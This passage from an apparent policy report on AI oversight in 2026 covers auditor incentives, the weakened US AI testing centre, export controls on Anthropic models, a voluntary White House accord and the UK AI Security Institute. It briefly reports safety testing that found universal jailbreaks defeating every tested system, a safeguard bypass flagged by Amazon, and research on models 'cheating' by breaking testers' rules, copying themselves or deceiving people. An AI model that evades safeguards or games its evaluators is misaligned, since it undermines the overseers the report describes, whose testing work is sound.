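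To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards, and the model for it is the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. This would bring back a central body that the industry could try to capture, although it would approve auditors rather than AI models. The body could also compare auditors' results and notice if one never found anything wrong.

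The American board also shows how hard it is to change who pays auditors. Congress created it in 2002. Three former heads of the US markets regulator also urged Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but according to Duflo and colleagues, it did not. As of 2013, they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Congress had added supervision but left the old arrangement in place, much as the Basel Committee added a floor but let banks keep using their own models.

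### Matching the remedy to the dependence

An auditor that fears losing its fee needs different protection from one that fears losing access:

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | Economic dependence: the auditor's pay no longer comes directly from the company it checks | The company may still choose the auditor and limit what it sees |
| Assigned auditors | Economic dependence: the company can't shop for a lenient auditor | The company can still withhold information |
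| Access guaranteed by law | Informational dependence: the company can't shut out a critical evaluator | A paid auditor may still go easy on a client |
| A right to publish | The public's dependence on the company's own account | The auditor may have seen too little to say anything useful |
| Protection from dismissal | Both kinds: a critical auditor keeps its fee and its access until its term ends | The auditor may still want the company to renew its contract |

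METR already refuses the companies' money, so pooled fees would change little for it. It would gain more from guaranteed access and a right to publish. By contrast, an accounting or consulting firm that sells audits would still have a conflict of interest if the law let it see everything but the developer chose and paid it. It would be in much the same position as auditors in Gujarat under the old system, who could measure the pollution but had a reason not to.

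In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a partial remedy, a law requiring large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodeis new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. But any evaluator a company hires has a financial tie to it, so the plan would work better if evaluators were paid from a common pool. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

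The right to publish needs careful wording. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of an assessment's findings. More companies might then take part, but the public would be least likely to see the worst findings. Protection from dismissal should also cover employees who speak to evaluators, since the two former OpenAI employees say they lost their jobs because of such contact.

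Spot checks of AI audits would be harder to arrange than those in Gujarat, where an engineer could return to the same chimney ten days later. AI systems change so often that an audit's conclusions may be out of date within days or weeks, so a second team would have to test the same version at about the same time, with the same access. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, proposed by Rahman in 2012, in which the inspector's employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A government could have a known flaw planted in a developer's monitoring system and see whether the evaluator found it. But the developer would probably have to help, and it could tip off an evaluator it wanted to keep.

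Somebody must also be able to act on what evaluators find. Anthropic quickly fixed some of the serious flaws that METR found in March, but METR's public report describes no formal procedure to follow if the company had refused. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take unresolved problems to the company's board and, in particularly serious cases, to a government body.

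## The US government's AI testing centre and the voluntary accord

An American evaluator that wanted to tell the government about an unresolved danger in a company's model would probably go to a small Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. The office could run its own tests and might confirm the danger. But it couldn't make the company fix the model or delay the release, because no law requires AI companies to cooperate with the office or act on its findings.

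### What the companies let the centre test

President Biden's administration set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and shifted its focus from safety to innovation, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The centre then renegotiated both agreements to match the new priorities, and in May 2026 it signed three more with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In September Trump told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

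All five access agreements are voluntary. They let the centre test models before public release and continue studying them afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers find out whether a model that would normally refuse to write malicious code is able to write it. The agreements also allow classified testing, which experts from other agencies can join. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released.

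NIST expected this work to lead to "voluntary product improvements", which fairly describes the centre's power over companies. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also made the centre the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that an office with this role is not independent of the industry, however rigorous its tests. The centre has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, even though testing sometimes means annoying them. This conflict is a reason to worry about the centre's findings, though Hatheway does not identify one that it softened.

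### A budget of $10 million or $15 million

Reports of the centre's budget differ because of a loan. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives the regular allocation of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British counterpart's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million, which includes $5 million a year from a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, and puts the British budget at almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The loan covers only two years, so the lower figure is a better guide to what the centre can count on.

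Either sum is small for the centre's work. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. The centre also has less than a third of the British institute's staff. More money might not fix the staff shortage quickly, because the people the centre needs rarely work for governments. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Axios that less than 1 per cent of people with PhDs in AI go into government.

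The staff the centre does have are widely respected. In July 2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, a former colleague of Amodei. Critics who think METR is too close to Anthropic's circle could therefore make much the same criticism of the government's testers.

OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre. Transformer treats this as a sign that the British institute is better at the work. That may be true, but the American centre does some of its testing in secret, and companies could not publish classified findings.

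### A director, a web page and a halt to publication

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became the centre's director and lost the job four days later. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the Commerce Department chose somebody else while Burns was still being onboarded. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him.

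The White House did not apply concerns about the revolving door evenly. Those concerns could justify removing Burns, who would have been in charge of testing his former employer's models. But Christiano stayed, and Trump's first two senior AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were both technology investors.

On 5 May the centre announced its three new agreements. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the government's website, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Staff had orders to take the page down but did not know why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

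The Next Web describes a "knife fight" over who would test frontier models. The Commerce Department wanted to keep the job, while national security officials wanted to give it to the intelligence agencies because Anthropic's Mythos had found more than 10,000 unknown flaws in widely used software. Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to hand over models voluntarily if intelligence agencies tested them. Other aides thought any regulation would slow American companies down.

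On 21 May Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on frontier models at the last minute, saying he worried it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The Next Web reports that Silicon Valley's allies in the administration had lobbied against the order. Twelve days later, Trump signed an order. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls its text nearly identical to a draft leaked in May.

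The lobbying firm BGR compared the draft order with the signed version in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable changes. The draft had offered the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. It also adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the responsible agencies must consult.

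Those agencies are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, has them develop secret tests of how well models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director then decides which models are powerful enough for the order to cover. The Commerce Department is to advise through the head of NIST, and the order never mentions the testing centre. Developers take part voluntarily, and giving the government two days with a model would fall within the limit of "up to 30". The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing of AI models.

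A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The centre could still test models and share results within the government. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre still wasn't publishing its evaluations.

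Some secrecy may be justified, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help somebody do the same. But the centre had also published useful warnings. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asks for the centre to be allowed to publish where possible and points to its reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The halt does not look like a favour to American AI companies. Critical reports on DeepSeek helped them against a competitor, and OpenAI had called for a stronger centre a week before the news. It did spare them bad publicity about their own models, but nobody has reported that a company asked for the halt.

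### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This included foreigners in the United States, among them Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody that night (Kahn 2026), presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

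The letter relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies, according to Heal Security. In practice, officials used this export law to take a product off the American market as well, an example of Thelen's "conversion". Trump's order had ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models only ten days earlier, but it left the department's other legal powers unchanged.

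The trouble began when Amazon flagged a way to get round the models' safeguards. Axios reports that the government and industry had no agreed scale for judging how serious such a weakness was. One person familiar with the events thought a scale might have made the export controls unnecessary. The centre is the obvious body to develop one. It seems to have tested the model a few days before the ban, but Transformer reports that the results had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

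The government was thus relying on another company for a warning about Anthropic's models, and it had no good way to judge the warning. This dependence may have led to a decision that was too strict, whereas the usual worry is that regulators who rely on companies for information will be too lenient.

The controls lasted 18 days. In late June the department let Anthropic's foreign employees and a small group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls completely. According to DW, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them. It had also committed to work with the government on standards for releasing such models, though the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) gave no details.

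Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick's letter applied to one company, and no public process came before it.

### A request that OpenAI could hardly refuse

While Anthropic's models were still under export controls, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, but said it preferred not to release models this way. It announced a general release on 7 July, after tests and talks with officials.

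News reports described this as government approval, but a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it was not approval because OpenAI did not need permission. The law did not require permission, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's best products off the market, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the process "very productive".

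Informal requests are quick, which helps when models change every few months, but they are hard to challenge or improve. If the White House asks for too little testing, there is no published standard for anyone to criticise. If it asks for too much, the company has no decision to appeal against. The next company also can't be sure of getting the same treatment.

Fall resigned less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and the head of NIST became acting director, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. In November the centre still had no permanent leader.

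### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the centre, is not among the signatories. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
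2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether somebody fixes the problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains. It also doesn't set technical standards for the audits or designate auditors, so a company can apparently choose and pay its own, as polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old rules.

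The accord could still lead to binding rules. Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. A company that has already hired an auditor and set up a committee has less to lose from a law that requires both, but it would also have a reason to want the law to require nothing more.

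On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, is to build a system for companies to warn the government about hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification.

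The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, but it commissioned a report on AI's risks from the president's science and technology advisers. The advisers include Sacks, who has opposed a national body to approve models.

By early November, officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Some people think this could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings to suit the industry. Either is possible, and outsiders can't easily tell which is happening while the centre publishes nothing.

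According to CNA, members of the Force met the companies on 3 December and set dates for the accord. By 31 December 2026 each company should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should have announced a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" for their board committees to have met.

The dates make the accord easier to check, because a journalist can ask on 1 January which auditor each company has hired, but they don't make the audits any better. With so few qualified evaluators, four weeks is a short time to agree on access and the right to publish. A company in a hurry may find it simplest to hire a firm that asks for little of either.

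### What the government needs from the companies

Trump's June order mentions most of the government's reasons for wanting the AI industry to succeed. Its opening section praises the industry's investment and promises to enhance America's "global AI dominance". It also tells officials to help federal agencies, rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including, where appropriate, the same powerful models that the NSA is supposed to assess. An official who delayed such a model because it was good at hacking would also delay a tool for defending hospitals against hackers.

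The race with China had the clearest effect on policy. Trump gave it as his reason for cancelling the May signing, and the government's maximum time with a new model then fell by two thirds. But concern about China can also be a reason to support testing. Budd supports the centre partly because it compares Chinese models with American ones, and NIST lists a clear understanding of international competition among the benefits of the agreements.

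Military dependence is harder to measure. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. The military wanted Anthropic's models enough to argue about the terms, but the government probably wouldn't have treated the company this way if it couldn't do without it.

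One explanation is that the government depends on the industry more than on any single company. Suppose four companies sell the military equally good models. If the government quarrels with one, it loses little because it can buy from the other three, but if it imposes a costly rule on all four, it may get worse models from all of them. A government in this position can be harsh towards one developer and still avoid general rules. In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic twice and asked the industry as a whole only for voluntary promises. The FDA similarly depends more on the drug industry than on any one drug company.

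The export controls fit this less well, because the government soon wanted Mythos back. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Wiles were both worried about what the model could do to the financial sector. Their concern helped to reopen talks with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The first outside organisations to regain access included American cybersecurity firms. If no competitor's model was as good at finding software flaws, Anthropic was briefly in a stronger position than a supplier with three equally capable competitors.

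### Capture or presidential control?

The shorter testing period is the best evidence of regulatory capture in this history. The industry's allies lobbied against the May order, Trump cancelled it, and the new version gave the government less time. But companies that wanted 14 days got 30, and Trump may already have agreed with them. Proving capture would also require showing that 30 days is too short to protect the public. That depends on how long a proper test takes, and because nothing has been published since June, outsiders have little evidence to judge by.

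The centre's weakness is less convincing evidence of capture, because companies that had captured the government to avoid scrutiny would probably not have asked it to strengthen the office that scrutinises them. OpenAI publicly asked for this in June, and by August it had asked policymakers to give the centre more money. Anthropic wanted a law that would let the government block unsafe models. The administration acted on neither proposal.

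OpenAI's request may still have been self-interested. A technical centre that can't compel anybody is easy for companies to accept as a regulator, especially if the alternative is an intelligence agency or fifty state governments. Support for the centre is evidence against the idea that companies want no testing at all, but it is consistent with what one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested, that large companies want the law to codify what they already do.

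Presidential control explains more of what happened in 2026 than regulatory capture does. The White House removed a director, stopped the centre from publishing, and had the centre's staff report informally to the president's aides. It also kept the decisions on Mythos and GPT-5.6 for itself. The companies gained little from most of these steps. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute critical of the accord, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required executive discretion and secrecy.

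The record also contains signs of favouritism towards OpenAI. The government gave Anthropic a binding order but only made a request of OpenAI, and the White House apparently held Burns's time at Anthropic against him but not his time at OpenAI. However, OpenAI agreed to what the government wanted, so officials had no need to force it. They had also had two weeks to learn from the disruption the export controls had caused. Anthropic's models were back on the market before OpenAI's model was generally available, which would be surprising if the government had planned to help OpenAI.

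This kind of discretion can later lead to capture. When a few advisers decide each case, a company needs to persuade only them, and there is no public record of what it told them. Axios observed that AI companies now need to keep the government happy. A company that does so may get lenient treatment even if its model is unsafe.

US federal policy on frontier models was easy to change in 2026 because so little of it was in law, and its direction shifted almost every month. But testing by the centre has remained voluntary under both presidents since the first agreements in 2024, and the June order and the accord also rely on companies' consent. This may be path dependence, with each voluntary arrangement making the next one more likely because companies and officials have already agreed on the terms and got used to them.

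The companies have not yet publicly threatened to use their right to withdraw. Anthropic's agreement was still in force in May, and the centre seems to have tested the company's model in June. But future cooperation may be less certain. A company that had shared a model with the government shortly before the government banned that model might well share its next one later, or with the safeguards on.

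### Bills to put the centre into law

Two proposals in the House of Representatives would give the centre a legal basis, so that a president could no longer abolish it or change its job with a memo. Transformer sets out the details:

| | The centre in 2026 | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decisions by the administration | An act of Congress | An act of Congress |
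| Funding | $10 million a year, plus a two-year loan | Up to $20 million | $100 million |
| Location | Inside NIST | Inside NIST, with a study of moving it | Elsewhere in the Commerce Department |
| Developers' duties | None | None | Hire a licensed auditor, but no duty to follow its advice |

The House Science Committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act in June. Some members wanted to raise the centre's funding well above $20 million, but a procedural rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling another committee had set. The act would mostly let the centre continue its present work with more security and slightly more money. That could help it recruit, since people may hesitate to join an office that has lost two directors in one year.

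The Great American AI Act would change much more by having the centre license and oversee independent verification organisations. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted the bill but had not introduced it by July, when Transformer judged that it had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Most Democrats objected to its preemption of state AI laws. Like the 2016 chemicals reform, the draft pairs stronger federal oversight with limits on state law.

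Some members of the House have discussed moving the centre to the energy, defence or state department. It is currently part of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote economic growth. That could conflict with safety, as METI's promotion of nuclear power did in Japan. However, moving the centre to the defence department would be an odd way to reduce economic dependence, since that department buys from the companies the centre tests.

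The November election probably made a law on the centre slightly more likely. Any bill that the present Congress does not pass by early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses and can drop the preemption clause that most of them disliked, but that would remove the industry's main reason to support the bill. Republicans such as Budd want the centre to do more, so a narrow bill could win support from both parties.

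Trump would still have to sign the bill, or two thirds of each house would have to override his veto. He might accept a bill that made the centre permanent and left testing voluntary, since he would concede little by doing so. He would find it much harder to accept a requirement that companies submit their models after he ruled out compulsory licensing in June. Even if he signed a bill that authorised $100 million, Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending law each year.

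## The UK AI Security Institute and the law that was promised

Like its American counterpart, the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power over AI companies, but it has several times the funding and still publishes its findings. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour has governed since that year's election but has not introduced the law.

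### Testing by invitation

The British government set up the institute in 2023. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed that November to let governments test their frontier models before release. The agreement is not legally binding, but the companies have mostly kept to it. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*).

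The institute tests whether a model can do dangerous things, such as break into computer systems, help a beginner with risky laboratory work, copy itself or deceive people. In February 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had run more than 30 such tests in a couple of months, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence*.

The institute's staff also look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of defeating a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Once a model is on sale, the institute can keep testing it as any customer could.

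The institute spends about £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column that favours the institute. They can judge a company's claims for themselves, which the FAA often could not do with Boeing's. They also run the tests, so a developer can't send them a flattering selection of results, as Chubu Electric did with its earthquake simulations.

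But the institute can't buy access to a model that a company won't share. It also could not build a comparable model to study on its starting budget of £100 million over two years, which Chatham House, a foreign policy think tank, compares unfavourably with what the major AI companies spend in a single week.

### The model that Britain did not get

In September 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said only a set of American organisations had access. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic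 to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

The interruption seems to have been short and partial. De Zoete said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and on 12 October Narayan announced that it was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. He was confident that access would continue but added that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

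The institute therefore needs permission from the company and, increasingly, from the American government. The promised law would have helped more with the company than with the American government. Parliament could require a company to submit any model it wants to sell in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. Parliament also could not override an American order like the export controls of June.

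### Three memoranda

While the bill was delayed, DSIT, which was then responsible for both the bill and the institute, signed memoranda with three companies whose models the institute tests. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in February, has one clause on safety research among several on public services and the economy. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in July, puts the use of AI and the building of infrastructure before safety research. Only DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in December, mentions access to models for testing.

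| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Continue joint research with the institute on capabilities and security risks | Possibly expand work with the institute, including a programme for sharing technical information | Give the institute "priority technical access" to frontier models, and do joint research |
| Public services | Help citizens find government information and services | Help civil servants work faster, perhaps in justice, defence and education too | Explore a "Gemini for Government" and a version of Gemini based on England's curriculum |
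| Investment and infrastructure | Secure the supply chain for advanced AI | Explore a role in AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres | Support the launch of automated laboratories |
| Science and business | Support start-ups and universities, and share data on how people use AI | Create resources for British developers and start-ups | Give British scientists priority access to its scientific models |

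All three are voluntary and not legally binding. None sets a minimum number of days for testing, lists the models it covers or gives the institute a right to publish. Separate agreements may deal with these points. Google DeepMind announced a separate research agreement with the institute on the same day as its memorandum (Isaac and Larter, 2025, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*).

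The economic clauses have had visible results. DSIT chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The assistant will start by helping people find work. When it announced the Google DeepMind memorandum, DSIT (2025) said that a technology pact with the United States had helped secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone.

The memoranda include terms meant to keep procurement fair. Google DeepMind's, for example, gives the company neither an advantage nor a disadvantage when it bids for government work. But none has a similar term separating the institute's findings from the commercial talks. A tester who found a serious flaw in Claude would be criticising the supplier that her own department had chosen for a public service. Japan's energy ministry had the same conflict when it both promoted nuclear power and housed the regulator.

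### From manifesto to "exploring"

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). The government repeated the commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out the laws it plans to introduce, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year. Jackson reports that one key aim was to turn the companies' promise to submit models for testing into a legal duty.

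Kyle also said that he would "shortly launch a consultation". More than a year later DSIT had not held one, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025) reports that by December 2025 his successor, Liz Kendall, had all but confirmed that there would be no bill. She signed the Google DeepMind memorandum that month. In a House of Lords discussion of AI legislation in July 2026, the minister referred instead to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

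Andy Burnham became prime minister the same month. His government's AI policy update, published on 7 September, listed no bill on frontier AI. The next day, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support a Labour MP's bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that could escape human control. It also said they were "exploring" narrower measures on national security. The following week, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI bill, citing the "scale and seriousness" of the threats to human rights, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

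At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the data centres to build it and its copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer who thought this overstated the law. A developer that copies books without a licence risks a lawsuit, but it is not forbidden to train a model. Narayan's argument also doesn't address models built in America and used in Britain. Narayan himself warned in his speech on 12 October that much of the technology Britain depends on comes from abroad, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

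### Why there is still no bill

Ministers say that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, because the technology has so many uses, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This approach is reasonable for a hospital's scheduling software, but the manifesto promise covered only a handful of companies, so it was always meant as an exception.

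Uncertainty about what to require may have played a part. Breese describes legislators caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harms that AI already causes. Tests written into law could also become obsolete. However, the government's 2024 proposal was simply to make testing before release compulsory, and such a law could have left the choice of tests to the institute. Ministers who were unsure about the rest could have held the consultation.

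There is more evidence that the government wanted to please Washington. According to Jackson, anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill for this reason. The timing fits, because Kyle made his promise before Trump took office. Chatham House likewise concludes that the government pledged regulation but concentrated on attracting American investment and bringing its business environment closer to America's. Growth and good relations with Washington are hard to separate as motives, since much of the investment ministers want is American. Voters do not seem to have been the obstacle. City AM reports polling in which three quarters of the public wanted the institute to have legal powers.

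Fear of losing access is another plausible reason for the delay. Narayan clearly valued Britain's access, which he called "really, really unique" in August, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. A company that disliked a bill could stop sharing its models while Parliament debated it. Once the bill passed, the company would have to share them or stop selling in Britain. The risk would be greatest before the law took effect, so informational dependence could discourage a government from passing the law that would reduce it. The evidence is only indirect, though, and the bill had stalled long before the trouble over Mythos 5.1. Delaying the bill did not secure Britain's access either, because the White House still asked the companies to hold models back.

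None of this meets Wei and colleagues' test for regulatory capture. The reports describe ministers trying to please a foreign government, and they do not identify a company that got the bill dropped. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while he chaired ARIA, a public body that funds research. In a September letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this a clear conflict of interest. The bill had been in trouble for well over a year by then, so this revolving-door move came too late to explain the delay.

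### Publishing findings without a rule to enforce

The institute's publications are good evidence that it has not become lenient with the companies. In August and September 2026 it published unfavourable findings on OpenAI and Anthropic models. Its research covers what it calls "cheating", where a model goes beyond its task or breaks the testers' rules. More capable models may cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

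The developers' own safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable also list vulnerabilities that the institute found, according to Transformer.

But no British rule stops a company from releasing a model after a bad finding. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution at plants whose water and power the state pollution board could cut off. A bad finding from the institute causes a developer some embarrassment, so the developer has little reason to fight it. The institute's independence would come under more pressure if its findings could delay a release worth billions of pounds. Its freedom to publish is still valuable, as the silence of the American centre shows.

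The institute also publishes only part of what it knows. Its staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the chair of another Commons committee complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a meeting request.

The institute's findings do influence the government. In April 2026, after the institute found that Anthropic's first Mythos model was unusually good at cyberattacks, ministers warned business leaders in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). On 30 November Burnham told MPs that the institute believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The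 Budget had already added £500 million for testing models and for defences against cyberattacks. A commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* credits Burnham's change of heart to both the institute's warning and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

Most of these measures help potential victims protect themselves and require nothing of developers. The same is true of the changes Narayan proposed in October to a cyber security bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told IT Pro that the plans contained "no obligation on AI developers", and that even a duty to report incidents might apply only to operators of essential services.

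Burnham wants other countries to agree that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). At home, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations, but he did not announce a law requiring them to accept it.

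## AI laws built on the companies' own safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois passed rules for frontier developers while British ministers were still exploring them. All three states require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them.

### One design in three states

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad AI safety bill, siding with technology companies that called it too rigid. He asked a group of experts for recommendations instead, according to VINnews' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025). A year later he signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Illinois took many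 of its provisions from the California and New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The heaviest duties fall on the same companies in all three states. A company must have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its revenue in the previous year must have passed $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law, under which such a company must:

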